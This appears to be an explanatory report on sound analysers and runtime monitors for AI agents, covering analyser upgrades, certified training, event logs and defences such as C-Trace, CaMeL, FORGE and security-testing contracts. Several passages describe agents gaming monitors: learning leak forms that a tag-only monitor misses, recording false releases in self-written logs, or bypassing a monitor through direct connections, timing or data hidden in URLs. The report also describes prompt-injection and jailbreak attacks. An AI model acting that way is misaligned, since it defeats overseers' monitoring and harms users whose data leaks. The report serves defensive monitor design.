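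*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) also limits how far this approach can go. It studies programs that an analyser can handle without losing precision on one particular set of inputs. It proves that, for every non-trivial domain, no procedure can perfectly separate these programs from the rest, so no general tool can predict which programs a domain will handle precisely. A computer can still list enough of these programs to represent every behaviour found among them, but the list may leave out the particular program that someone has written.

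### What each kind of upgrade can change

Different upgrades can reverse different verdicts. The meaning of a reversal depends on which of the four views is used, so the table describes the supposed violation under each view after the upgrade.

| Upgrade | Verdicts it can reverse | A fact about behaviour | Fixed reference checker | Best available analyser | Measured error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
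| Richer domain: plain to split intervals on 10/x | Alarm to clearance, if the conditions of the proof hold | Never there | Still there, because the rule names plain intervals | Vanished on the day of the upgrade | Never there |
| Changed heuristics: a new way of widening on the circular index | Both directions | Never there | Unchanged | Appeared or vanished | Never there |
| Repaired soundness bug | Clearance to alarm | There all along if the program breaks the specification, otherwise never there | Appears only when the rule names the repaired version | Appeared on the day of the repair | There all along if the program breaks the specification, otherwise never there |
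| New observations: the edit observer when Oma's draft is unchanged | Alarm to clearance | Never there | Still there until the rule includes the observer | Vanished | Never there |
| Changed specification: integer overflow now counts as an error | Both directions | Appeared, because the rule is new | Appears only when the rule names a new checker | Appeared | Appeared, once someone has relabelled the test cases |

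If both versions of the analyser are sound, any program that only one of them accepts is safe, so changing the heuristics can only change which safe programs trigger false alarms. This is awkward for the view that the standard should follow the best available analyser, because a harmless program could comply in March, break the rule in April and comply again in May without any change to its code.

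A fixed reference checker avoids these changes. If the rule is defined by how programs behave, the reversed verdicts are evidence only about the analyser. People who judge monitors by measured error rates agree, but they have to measure the rates again because the new version may make mistakes on different programs.

Adding an observation is less likely than adding a heuristic to make a guard reject an action it used to accept. An additional service splits the possible worlds into smaller groups, and an action that was acceptable in every world of the old group is acceptable in every world of the new one. The best sound guard therefore never withdraws an acceptance when it gains a service, unless the new report reveals a world that the designer had left off the list. Narrowing the lower and upper bounds that Alglave and Cousot put on a designer's knowledge doesn't withdraw an acceptance either,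 because an action that passes under the bounds would pass for any body of knowledge between them that fits the recorded sources.

### Keeping the old analyser's clearances

A simple remedy is to clear a program if either the old analyser or the new one clears it. If both are sound, the combination is sound too, since every program it clears has passed a sound analyser. The combination still clears every program that the old analyser cleared. The operator can save time by running the old analyser only when the new one raises an alarm.

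Monniaux's team did something similar when predicting which data a processor will find in its cache, a small, fast memory. Quick approximate analyses settled most cases, and a slower exact analysis settled the rest. On many programs, the larger calculation that used these predictions finished sooner overall, because better predictions left it fewer cases to consider.

Combining the descriptions is better still. Both analysers over-approximate the values that can occur, so those values must fit both descriptions. Suppose x is −1 or 1 and the program computes 10/(x(x − 3)), which fails if x is 0 or 3. The interval [−1, 1] includes 0, and "odd" includes 3, so each analyser alone raises an alarm. The only odd numbers in [−1, 1] are −1 and 1, and neither causes an error, so an analyser that combines the two descriptions clears the program.

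A serious weakness of this remedy is that the combination also inherits the soundness bugs of both analysers. If the old analyser cleared dangerous programs, the combination will keep clearing them, as happened with Rust's old borrow checker during the changeover. The operator then has to repair or retire the old analyser and accept that some harmless programs will lose their clearance too.

Operators could save the descriptions that led to each clearance instead of keeping a growing collection of old analysers. For the circular index, the saved description would be [0, 42]. Checking this interval is easier than finding it, because the new version of the analyser only has to confirm that i starts in the interval and that one more pass through the loop keeps it there.

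Letting an action through whenever either the old or the new monitor clears it is much less attractive if the monitors are not sound. The combination catches only violations on which both raise an alarm. If each monitor catches 90% of violations and they miss entirely different ones, the combination catches 80%. Operators would have to weigh that loss against the false alarms they avoid.

### Keeping refusals in Tether

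People who run a monitor for security may worry more about losing a refusal than about losing a clearance. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) presents a monitor with a guarantee of this opposite kind, for agents that type commands into a terminal. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system, and translates them into actions such as "copy" or "upload". It makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits every action.

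In their example, a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent uploads the report, which the policy allows. It then copies the inventory over the report, so Tether marks the report as sensitive. When the agent repeats the upload command, Tether blocks it.

Each rule in a policy can allow an action, deny it or not apply. A single denial overrides any number of permissions, and if no rule applies, the policy uses a default decision. Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that if one rule denies an action in some state, the policy still denies that action in that state after someone adds more rules, even if those rules allow it.

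Adding a rule can sometimes turn a refusal into a permission without breaking the guarantee. If Tether refused an action only by default, a new rule can allow it. The guarantee also holds only "in that state", and a new rule can change which state Tether reaches. Suppose the company adds a rule that forbids copying the inventory. Tether now refuses the copy, so the report stays public and the second upload, previously refused, goes through. Allowing it is correct because the report no longer contains anything sensitive.

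An operator can get a stronger guarantee by making the old policy a requirement of the new one. Sistla and colleagues prove that a composite policy never allows what a required policy denies in the same state, whether the denial came from a rule or from the default. The agent may then act only if both policies allow it, whereas clearing whatever either analyser clears requires only one to agree. This preserves the old policy's refusals, but the agent loses any action that only one of the policies allows.

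Tether's proofs cover changes to the policy, but the separate component that translates commands into actions can also change. Tether currently treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having passed information between them. A more precise version might determine that nothing passed and allow an upload that the old version refused, even though the rules were the same. The proofs don't establish whether such a change would be correct.

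Sistla and colleagues tested the whole system on two sets of recorded coding tasks. The system blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs in one set and 5.0% in the other. These figures exclude attacks that went through databases or background programs, and attacks that broke no information-flow rule.

### Replaying old cases

No general method can predict which verdicts an upgrade will reverse, so operators have to test the upgrade. They can keep the cases the old monitor decided, run the new version on all of them and examine every difference, as the Rust developers do with published packages. Zheng and Yao suggest a similar comparison between versions of an analyser to find where precision has got worse.

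A clearance that the new monitor withdraws needs the closest check. If someone shows that the program breaks the specification, the old monitor had a soundness bug. If someone proves that the program is safe, the new monitor has raised a false alarm, and the operator may want to keep the old clearance. New clearances also need checking, because the new monitor may be less conservative rather than more precise. Checking is easier with exact analyses, because two correct versions must agree on every case. Monniaux's team found a subtle bug in their cache analysis by comparing its results with those of a slower method.

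For an AI agent, the saved case has to include everything the monitor could observe at the time. In the passport example, a draft needs a new picture check, form check and confirmation after Oma edits it. Testing the new guard on today's draft with last week's history would therefore show a reversal that the upgrade did not cause.

Replaying a whole run is harder than replaying a single decision. If the new monitor refuses a third step that the old one allowed, the agent would have done something else at the fourth, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The two monitors can be compared fairly only up to and including their first disagreement in each run. To learn about later steps, the operator has to run the agent again.

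Suppose an operator replays 3,000 randomly chosen actions that the old monitor cleared, and the new monitor clears them all. The operator can then be 95% confident that the new monitor would refuse fewer than 1 in 1,000 previously cleared actions of the same kind. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day could still get up to 100 new refusals daily, so the operator may want to keep running the old monitor alongside the new one for a while.

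## Do verdicts follow what a system does, or how it is written and recorded?

Upgrading an analyser can change its verdict on an unchanged program. Rewriting a program without changing what it does can also change the verdict, even if the analyser stays the same. Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni list the way code is written among the factors that determine an analyser's precision, along with the abstract domain and the method of finding a fixpoint. If a rule defines violations by a checker's verdict, one operator may comply and another violate the rule even though their systems behave identically.

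### Two programs that reveal nothing

An information-flow monitor is meant to stop secret data from influencing public output. A popular method is to tag secret data and anything the program computes from it. Suppose s is a secret bit and anyone can read the variable `out`. Tagging catches a program that copies s into `out`, but it misses one that reveals s by setting `out` to 1 if s is 1 and to 0 otherwise, because that program only assigns constants to `out`, and constants aren't tagged.

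Assaf and Naumann (2016), in *Calculational Design of Information Flow Monitors*, describe a simple remedy in which the monitor also raises an alarm whenever a program tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. This catches the leak, but it flags a program that tests the secret `s` and sets `out` to 0 on both branches, even though that program reveals nothing. If the programmer deletes the test and sets `out` to 0 directly, the monitor clears the program.

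| Program | Reveals s? | Tags only | Tags and branch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set `out` to 0 | No | Cleared | Cleared |
| If s is 1, set `out` to 0; otherwise set `out` to 0 | No | Cleared | False alarm |
| Copy s into `out` | Yes | Alarm | Alarm |
| If s is 1, set `out` to 1; otherwise set `out` to 0 | Yes | Wrongly cleared | Alarm |

The first two programs behave alike, and so do the last two. Each monitor gives different verdicts to one of the pairs.

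Assaf and Naumann also define an ideal monitor, which follows the actual run and every alternative run that the observer could not distinguish from it at the start. It raises an alarm if `out` could differ between these runs. Its verdicts depend only on what the program does, so it treats both pairs consistently. No program can follow all the alternative runs of every program, so the ideal monitor serves as a standard for designing other monitors.

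They derive practical monitors by replacing the alternative runs with an abstract description, and one of these monitors uses intervals. For the second program in the table, intervals give [0, 0] for `out` on the branch that the program did not take. The actual value is also 0, so the monitor can rule out a leak. But if t is another secret that is either 0 or 1, and the untaken branch sets `out` to t − t, plain interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for `out` and the false alarm returns.

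### Why every useful analyser depends on the code

Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues prove in *Abstract Extensionality* that this is a general feature of abstract interpretation. They start with three short loops. The first sets x to 10 and subtracts 1 while x is above 0. The second sets x to 10 and subtracts 2 while x is above 1. Both end with x at 0. The third sets x to −9 and adds 2 while x is below 0, and ends with x at 1.

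For the first two loops, an interval analyser finds that x lies in [0, 10] at the start of each pass. The first loop stops only when x is at most 0, which leaves the single value 0. The second stops when x is at most 1, which leaves [0, 1]. The third loop also ends with [0, 1]. Suppose each program then computes 10/(x − 1):

| Loop | Real final value of x | Interval for x | Verdict on 10/(x − 1) |
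|---|---|---|---|
| Down from 10 in ones | 0 | [0, 0] | Cleared |
| Down from 10 in twos | 0 | [0, 1] | False alarm |
| Up from −9 in twos | 1 | [0, 1] | True alarm |

The analyser gives different results for two programs that end the same way, and the same result for two that end differently.

Bruni and colleagues show that, for every abstract domain except two trivial kinds, some pair of equivalent programs gets different analysis results. One trivial kind loses no information, so an analyser using it would have to compute a program's exact behaviour, which is impossible in general. The other kind gives the same description to everything. The verdicts of any usable, informative analyser therefore depend partly on how the code is written. The proof leaves out widening, so better handling of loops would not remove this dependence.

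The proof includes a recipe for spoiling an analysis. Suppose x is 1 or 3, and a program adds 1 to it. A programmer can wrap the addition in two tests:

1. Check whether x is 1 or 3.
2. If so, check whether x is neither 1 nor 3.
3. If the second check succeeds, set y to 2 and x to 0. Otherwise, add 1 to x as before.

The second check can never succeed after the first, so the program behaves as it did before. But the interval for {1, 3} includes 2, which would pass the second check, so the analyser has to account for instructions that never run. It reports that x may be anything from 0 to 4 and y anything from 0 to 2, when x is only ever 2 or 4 and y stays at 0. A similar trick works on every program for most standard domains. Programmers already use code like this to make software harder to reverse-engineer.

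Making a harmless program look suspicious is mechanical, but rewriting one so that the analysis clears it may take ingenuity. In domains like parity, where the analysis always ends without widening, no algorithm can rewrite every program into an equivalent one that causes no false alarms. Such an algorithm could be used to tell whether any program ever finishes, because a lossless analysis of the rewritten program would show that no final state is possible exactly when the original runs forever.

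*Logics for Extensional, Locally Complete Analysis via Domain Refinements* (Ascari, Bruni and Gori, 2023) gives rules for carrying out part of a proof in a more precise domain and bringing the result back to the original one. With these rules, every valid statement of the kind studied there has a proof, however the code is written. For the loop that counts down in twos, the more precise domain could also record parity. Since x is always even and lies in [0, 1], it must be 0. But somebody has to find the right domain for each proof, and an analyser that always combined intervals with parity would still give different verdicts on some pairs of programs that do the same thing.

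If an analyser is sound, the way a program is written can cause a false alarm but can't get a dangerous program cleared. When two programs behave identically and a sound analyser clears one, their shared behaviour must satisfy the specification, so any alarm on the other is false. The monitor that relies on tags alone lacks this protection, and a programmer can get a leak past it by rewriting the third program in the first table as the fourth.

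People who define violations by behaviour can therefore treat both programs alike and attribute the difference in verdicts to the analyser. A rule tied to a fixed checker partly regulates the form of the code. If the rule is tied to the best available analyser instead, each upgrade can change which forms are acceptable. Measured error rates also depend on form, since an agent that starts writing its loops differently may cause more false alarms without behaving any worse.

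### Programs that an analyser can handle without loss

An operator might want a list of programs certain not to cause this trouble. Carpenter and Giacobazzi study the programs that an analyser can handle without losing precision on a fixed set of expected inputs. They consider the best analysis of each program as a whole, so whether a program belongs to this class depends only on what it computes, not on how it is written.

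Suppose the expected inputs are 0 and 10, and a program returns 100 if its input is 7 and otherwise runs forever. The program never returns anything on the expected inputs, but the interval [0, 10] includes 7, so even the best interval analysis has to report 100 as a possible output. This program is outside the class that Carpenter and Giacobazzi are interested in.

They prove that no procedure can list exactly the programs in the class, as long as the domain is non-trivial and can't describe the expected inputs exactly. For any procedure that lists only members of the class, one can construct a member that it leaves out. So ignoring how programs are written does not make the class any easier to list exactly.

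It is still possible to cover every behaviour in the class, using a transformation that turns any program into a member. For the inputs 0 and 10, the transformed program works like this:

1. If the input lies outside [0, 10], run the original program as usual.
2. If the input lies inside [0, 10], run the original program and hold back its output.
3. Release the output if it falls within the best interval for the outputs that the original gives on 0 and 10. Otherwise, run forever.

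The example program produces no output on 0 or 10, so the transformed version runs forever on 7 too, instead of outputting 100. The best analysis now correctly reports that the transformed version produces no output.

The transformation preserves the behaviour, on every input, of any program already in the class. Transforming all programs in turn therefore produces a list with at least one program for every behaviour found in the class. By a standard result, one can also choose the list so that a procedure can decide whether any given program text is on it. The theorem requires a domain, such as intervals, whose descriptions a program can test and compute step by step.

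For a program outside the class, the transformation removes some outputs, but only on unexpected inputs. On the inputs 0 and 10, the output always falls within the interval for the real outputs, so the program releases it. If the promise about the inputs holds, users would see no difference except in speed.

### A duty to use a form the checker can follow

Carpenter and Giacobazzi do not discuss regulation or AI agents, so any lesson for either is an inference. Their theorem suggests that a rule could require every program to take an approved form without forbidding any behaviour in the class. An operator whose program was not in that form would have to rewrite it, but could keep its behaviour the same.

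This supports the view that a violation is whatever a fixed checker rejects, because it weakens the complaint that such rules punish harmless behaviour. Java programmers already accept this kind of duty when they initialise a variable to satisfy the compiler.

The theorem shows that approved forms exist for these behaviours, but it is a long way from a practical rule. No procedure can always tell whether the transformation has changed what a program does. The transformed program may be very slow, because it may have to run the original on many other inputs before it releases an output. It also contains the original code, so an analyser that works through it instruction by instruction may raise the same false alarms as it did for the original.

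A regulator could separate the duty to write programs in an approved form from the rule about what programs do. If the checker could not analyse a harmless program, its operator would have to rewrite it before running it, while an operator whose program caused harm would face a penalty for the harm. The difference is like that between keeping untidy accounts and stealing. This separation also fits the burden of proof that a rule about behaviour needs, because writing a program in the approved form is one way to show in advance that it complies.

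### One run and two event logs

A program's text determines what the program can do, but many monitors for AI agents work from a log of events, and somebody has to decide what counts as an event. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) points out that one run of an agent can have several logs, and that monitors reading different logs may reach different verdicts on whether the agent broke a rule.

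In their example, the rule is that after anyone acquires a resource, someone must release it before anyone acquires it again. An agent acquires a resource, such as a file, and then asks a sub-agent to work on it. The designer of the log could record the main agent's release when it hands over the work, or after the sub-agent has finished. If the log also records the sub-agent's use of the file, the two versions are:

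| Event | Release recorded at the handover | Release recorded at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main agent acquires the file | Main agent acquires the file |
| 2 | Main agent releases the file | Sub-agent acquires the file (rule broken) |
| 3 | Sub-agent acquires the file | Sub-agent releases the file |
| 4 | Sub-agent releases the file | Main agent releases the file |

A monitor can enforce the rule with one bit that records whether anyone holds the file. Both logs record the same actions, which the agents took in the same order, but the monitor raises an alarm only on the second. With the first log, the bit goes on, off, on and off. With the second, the bit is already on when the log shows the sub-agent acquiring the file, so the monitor raises an alarm at event 2.

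A more precise monitor would not help, because each monitor already applies the rule exactly to the log it receives. Neither log is simply false. The main agent stopped using the file at the handover but remained responsible for it until the end, and the rule does not specify whether "release" means the end of use or the end of responsibility. Alglave and Cousot's guarantee assumes that the records agree with what the components did, and here two different records arguably both do.

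Behaviour-defined rules have this difficulty too. There is no fact about whether the agents broke the rule until somebody defines "acquire" and "release". If the purpose is to stop two agents from changing a file at the same time, the designer could define holding the file as having permission to write to it. The operating system could then record who has that permission, and there would be only one correct log. If the purpose is to ensure that somebody is always responsible for the file, the designer could add a "lend" event for handovers. Barke and Murali conclude that the method of turning runs into logs needs its own careful definition.

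A log can also make different behaviour look the same. Barke and Murali describe an e-mail agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a reply. If the log records only the reading and sending of e-mails, it is identical to the log of an agent that leaked nothing. One remedy they suggest is to forbid every action the designer has not explicitly modelled. A monitor would still have to observe the leak to block it, but it would not need a rule about passwords.

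A duty to leave a clear record is easy to justify for some actions. Barke and Murali give the example of a shopping agent that must log a confirmation event before it exchanges an item. If the customer writes "yes, swap it" but the agent never records a confirmation, the monitor blocks the exchange even though the customer agreed. The agent can fix this by asking for confirmation in the required way, which takes the customer a few seconds and makes any later dispute much easier to settle.

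### Training neural networks that a checker can follow

Programmers adapt their code to a checker by hand. Developers of neural networks have automated the process, in what they call certified training.

A network that classifies images may change its answer when someone alters the pixels very slightly. To certify the network's answer for an image, a verifier has to prove that no alteration within a set limit changes that answer. In one common test, each colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 255. Exact verification is NP-hard, so verifiers often start with an over-approximation.

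The simplest one is interval bound propagation, which passes intervals through the network one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the calculation for a layer that computes Wz + b, where W is a table of weights. If the inputs have centres μ and radii r, the outputs have

centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| means W without its minus signs.

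A tiny network shows how this loses information. Its input x lies between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x + 2 and x + 1, and the second subtracts x + 1 from x + 2, so the output is always 1. The first layer's intervals have centres 2 and 1, each with radius 1. Subtracting them gives a centre of 1, but the radii add up to 2, so the output interval is [−1, 3]. If the specification requires a positive output, the analyser raises a false alarm. A second network that ignores x and computes 2 − 1 has the same output, but the analyser clears it.

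Certified training pushes networks towards the second kind. During training, the developers calculate the worst result that the intervals allow and adjust the weights to improve it. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, so the finished network is much easier to certify.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, trace the use of intervals in certified training to work by Gowal and colleagues in the late 2010s. To keep training stable, that version had to increase the permitted alteration gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues combined intervals with tighter bounds, but switched to plain intervals as training went on. Tighter bounds describe the network more accurately, but they do not necessarily lead to better certified training, according to a 2022 result by Jovanović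 and colleagues cited in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026).

This was still true in 2026. Kaulen and colleagues say that interval methods currently give the best results "despite relying on a relatively loose over-approximation". *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says intervals are preferred because they work well in optimisation, the process of adjusting the weights, while tighter bounds are preferred for checking a finished network. Networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more, and researchers are trying to make that training easier, so intervals may not keep their lead.

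These results give a reason to doubt that a standard should follow the most precise analyser available. That analyser may work best for judging a finished system but poorly for guiding its development. A developer can use a crude analyser during training and a precise one for the final verdict.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, networks adapted to the checker so that they can be certified generally do far worse on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. Developers have to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for stronger guarantees, and no single method is best for every trade-off. After tuning the methods more carefully, Kaulen and colleagues also found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially when the permitted alterations were larger. *Position* (2025), a critique of treating such certificates as proof of security, notes that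 until very recently these techniques worked on only a few types of network.

Interval analysis loses accuracy, but it does not entirely rule out the desired behaviour. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with intervals are universal approximators, meaning that they can come as close as desired to any continuous function. As with Carpenter and Giacobazzi's list, a suitable form exists but may be hard to find. The paper also cites later work by Mirman and colleagues that found fundamental limits to what intervals can certify.

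### When adapting to the checker is harmful

Training a network to pass a sound verifier can't produce a false certificate, just as editing Java or Rust code until the compiler accepts it does no harm. But the network may get worse in ways the verifier doesn't measure. For example, a network that gives the same answer for every image is perfectly robust but useless, so developers also reward correct answers during training.

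The checker used in training does not have to be sound, as long as a sound one gives the final verdict. Kaulen and colleagues describe a successful training method called SABR, which calculates intervals for only a small part of the permitted alterations, around a point where an attack does a lot of damage, so it can miss alterations that fool the network. But the developers use the result only to adjust the weights, and an exact verifier later decides which answers to certify. A mistake in training therefore makes the network harder to certify but does not produce a false certificate.

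Adaptation is dangerous when the final verdict comes from an unsound checker. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent and penalises it whenever a monitor that uses only tags raises an alarm. The monitor flags a program that copies the secret into `out` but misses the version that leaks it through a branch. Training could teach the agent to write the second version, and the alarms would stop while the leaks continued. If the monitor also used the branch rule, it would flag both versions, and the agent would have to stop leaking the secret through `out` to avoid penalties. It might still leak the secret through the program's running time, because the soundness proofs for such monitors do not cover timing.

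The safest course for a monitor with known gaps is to keep its verdicts out of training, as CURA's developers recommend for their monitor. Certified training suggests that developers can use verdicts in training much more freely when the checker is sound and the specification is precise, but few monitors of general-purpose agents meet both conditions.

Event logs can make adaptation harmful even if the monitor applies its rule perfectly. If the agents write their own log, training may teach the main agent to record a release at the handover but keep editing the file. The log would then satisfy the rule while two agents changed the file at once. If the operating system instead records the release and withdraws the main agent's write permission at the same time, the agent can get a clean log only by giving up the file.

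## Can anyone supply what a soundness proof assumes about an AI system?

When an operating system records that an agent has given up a file and withdraws its write permission at the same moment, it supplies two things that a monitor's soundness proof assumes, a true record and control over the action. For flight-control software, the programming language and the hardware provide much of what such a proof assumes. For an AI agent, somebody has to build each of these things or show that it already exists. People who want a monitor's clearance to be a guarantee believe this is possible for at least some rules, while people who judge monitors by measured error rates doubt it for most of the rules that matter.

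### What the proof needs

Suppose a shop's agent writes to customers under the rule "send no marketing to anyone who has not consented". A proof that its monitor is sound needs four inputs:

- A model of the possible behaviours and worlds. The proof covers only what the model includes. If the designer forgot that customers can withdraw consent by telephone, the monitor will clear e-mails to people who have done so, and the proof will still be valid.
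- A reliable record of events. If the software that labels messages fails to notice that one is marketing, the monitor applies the rule correctly to the wrong facts.
- A precise meaning for each term in the rule. A receipt that recommends other products may or may not count as marketing. Until someone decides, the proof has no definite set of permitted behaviours to refer to.
- Control over every route to an effect. If the agent can run a script that connects directly to a mail server, the monitor never gets to make a decision.

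Caution can make up for some gaps in knowledge. A designer who is unsure which worlds are possible can include extra ones, as with the most permissive sound guard, and a monitor can treat an unclear message as marketing. Both choices cause false alarms. Caution doesn't help, however, if there is a route around the monitor.

### Data-protection rules with an exact record

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) comes close to meeting these conditions for part of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Its monitor, C-Trace, enforces four principles. An agent needs prior consent for some uses of personal data, may use data only for declared purposes, may handle only the data each purpose requires, and must not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for it to be erased.

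C-Trace intercepts every tool call and every message. It labels each with the kinds of data it contains and the purposes it serves, then checks the labels against the rules and the earlier events in the session. If a user writes, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," C-Trace ignores the claim and blocks the marketing e-mail, because only the application's own consent form can create a consent event.

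The tests used four agents, for a shop, an airline, a medical-records system and a bank. Kahani and colleagues told the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, to carry out requests without objecting, so that its own refusals would not inflate the monitor's results. Each agent went through 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each principle. Half were requests that a program had reworded in various styles, and half began with a published jailbreak prompt. Each agent also went through 50 ordinary dialogues and 50 harmless ones that looked suspicious, such as one in which a customer volunteered an address.

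Without a monitor, the agents committed the intended violation in 1,033 of the 1,600 attack dialogues. Given exact labels, C-Trace let none of these violations through and raised no false alarms in the 400 harmless dialogues. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data, let through nearly all the consent violations because it examines each event separately and keeps no record of consent.

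C-Trace's perfect recall is less surprising than it sounds because, as Kahani and colleagues say, the monitor detects every violation "by construction" when its labels are exact. A separate program judged whether each attack had succeeded, but it read the same record and policy as the monitor. The test therefore confirms that the software works as designed and that a monitor for these rules needs memory. It does not establish that anyone can produce exact labels from ordinary language.

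To measure how much the labels matter, the researchers randomly deleted some data labels and counted the violations C-Trace missed. In a separate test on harmless dialogues, they added wrong labels and counted false alarms. The ranges below cover the four agents, and those for missed violations also cover the four principles.

| Error rate in the labels | Violations missed after deletions | False alarms after additions |
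|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 0–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 0–60% | 0–54% |

An attacker could do more damage than random deletions, by finding a way of writing an address that the labelling software always misses.

The meaning of the rules was not entirely settled either. Kahani and colleagues had a language model independently assess 251 of the violations using the text of the GDPR. It classified 88% of them as breaches, but only 71% of the consent cases, partly because it is unclear when a support channel that someone uses for another purpose needs fresh consent. A monitor can therefore be sound under one reading of the law and still allow something that another reading forbids.

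### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document, e-mail or web page that an agent will read. Several designs are meant to make the attack harmless even if the agent doesn't recognise it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other extracts information from untrusted text but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it, and checks these records before every tool call. A malicious e-mail can still change a value, such as an address that the second model extracts, but it cannot add a step to the program.

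CaMeL supplies much of what a proof needs, because its plan is a program with an exact meaning and every action passes through the interpreter. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of completed tasks "comparatively modest".

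FIDES, also from 2025, labels information by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. Its policy forbids consequential actions once the agent's context contains untrusted text, and forbids sending confidential information to unauthorised recipients.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general monitor called FORGE. It builds a graph of everything that may have influenced each action, and users write policies as logical rules about the graph. For example, a rule can forbid any outgoing message that depends on both untrusted and secret material. If an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, reads a secret file, and then tries to e-mail someone outside the company, FORGE blocks the e-mail. FORGE would allow the same e-mail if it depended only on public documents.

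FORGE cannot determine which earlier messages influenced a language model's output, so it treats every message in the model's history as an influence. This over-approximation can cause false alarms, but missing a real influence could let a violation through. FORGE's guarantee depends on two conditions that Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation (every relevant action must reach the monitor before it takes effect) and faithful observation (the facts given to the policy must be true).

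They compared policies on AgentDojo with an agent based on GPT-4o. Each of five rounds had 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks. In all four setups below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

| Added protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| A language model chooses the permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% |
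| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

FORGE's own policy kept the agent from finishing about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, and FIDES's policy kept it from finishing about three-fifths. FORGE's policy is less strict because it checks whether the user requested an action and where the action's details came from, so it can allow the action even after the agent has read untrusted text. The original FIDES system also hides some tool results from the agent's planner, so it may block a different share of tasks than its policy does inside FORGE.

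No proof supports the choice of permitted tools, but it kept 11 percentage points more of the harmless tasks than FORGE's own policy did. An operator willing to accept 3 successful attacks in 100 for that gain has good reason to prefer measured error rates to soundness.

Some of the attacks in the last column count as successes only because the agent attempted a forbidden action, even though FORGE stopped it. Without those, the rate for FORGE's own policy falls to 0.2%. The remaining successes were all in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this setup, so they do not contradict the guarantee. Palumbo and colleagues also say that the guarantee does not cover programs that open their own network connections without using the software FORGE monitors.

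Enforcement does not always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On an airline customer service benchmark, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5%. When it blocks an action, it returns the reason, so the agent can correct its mistake.

### Successors to CaMeL and FIDES

Later designs are meant to recover some of the lost tasks or cover more situations. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text use tools too, but restricts which calls it can make after reading. Trust labels usually only get stricter, so once an agent has read one untrusted page, everything it does later in the task may be off limits. *APPA* (2026) adds approved ways to recover from this. Its agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, and the researchers observed no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Even if those runs were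 typical, the true rate of successful attacks could be as high as about 0.2%.

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic to CaMeL so that a program can check a plan against rules about the order of its steps before the plan runs. This is static analysis in the original sense, and it is possible because CaMeL's plans are ordinary programs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to groups of agents. CaMeL separates trusted requests from untrusted text, and it assumes that the planner's input comes from a trusted user. If that input comes from another agent that has read a malicious page, the assumption is false even if the interpreter works correctly. In one example, the planning model of an e-mail agent reads a hidden instruction directly, and the attacker uses it to extract private information.

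### Contracts for agents that test security

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states most explicitly what a deployment has to provide. It considers agents that look for security holes in a client's website. These agents have to attack things, so a rule against attacks would be useless. The contract instead states which targets an agent may test, what kinds of action it may take, how many resources it may use and where it may send its findings.

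In one example, a contract lets the agent test any subdomain of example.com with up to 10,000 requests. The requests may only fetch information, and the agent may report only to the operator's dashboard. If a page redirects the agent to example-corp.com, the monitor blocks the next request because the new address is outside the contract, whether the agent made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction.

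David and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean to prove that every sequence of actions the monitor lets through satisfies the contract, whatever the agent tries. The proof assumes nothing about the language model. Applying it to a real system requires three further conditions, which Lean does not check:

- The software translates every real effect covered by the contract into a correct event.
- Every such event reaches the monitor before the effect occurs, and the agent cannot carry out an action after the monitor has refused it.
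- The software reports every disclosure that the contract is meant to cover.

Meeting these assumptions takes careful engineering. A monitor in the operating system kernel can tell which server the agent contacts, but encryption hides whether the request fetches information or submits it. A monitor for this contract therefore has to examine requests before encryption.

Even "any subdomain of example.com" is not precise enough, because some subdomains may point to another company's servers, which the client cannot give permission to attack. David and colleagues translate the phrase into a list of IP addresses and ports, which someone has to update as the addresses change.

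The guarantee also does not cover some harmful behaviour. The monitor's record of a request includes the server and the request's size, but not its full content. Suppose an attacker controls part of the client's site, and the agent puts a stolen password into the web address it requests from that site. If the software does not report the password as a disclosure, the record looks the same as one for an innocent request of the same size. The agent could also pass on information through the timing of its requests. And the monitor cannot distinguish the intentions of two agents that make identical requests for different reasons.

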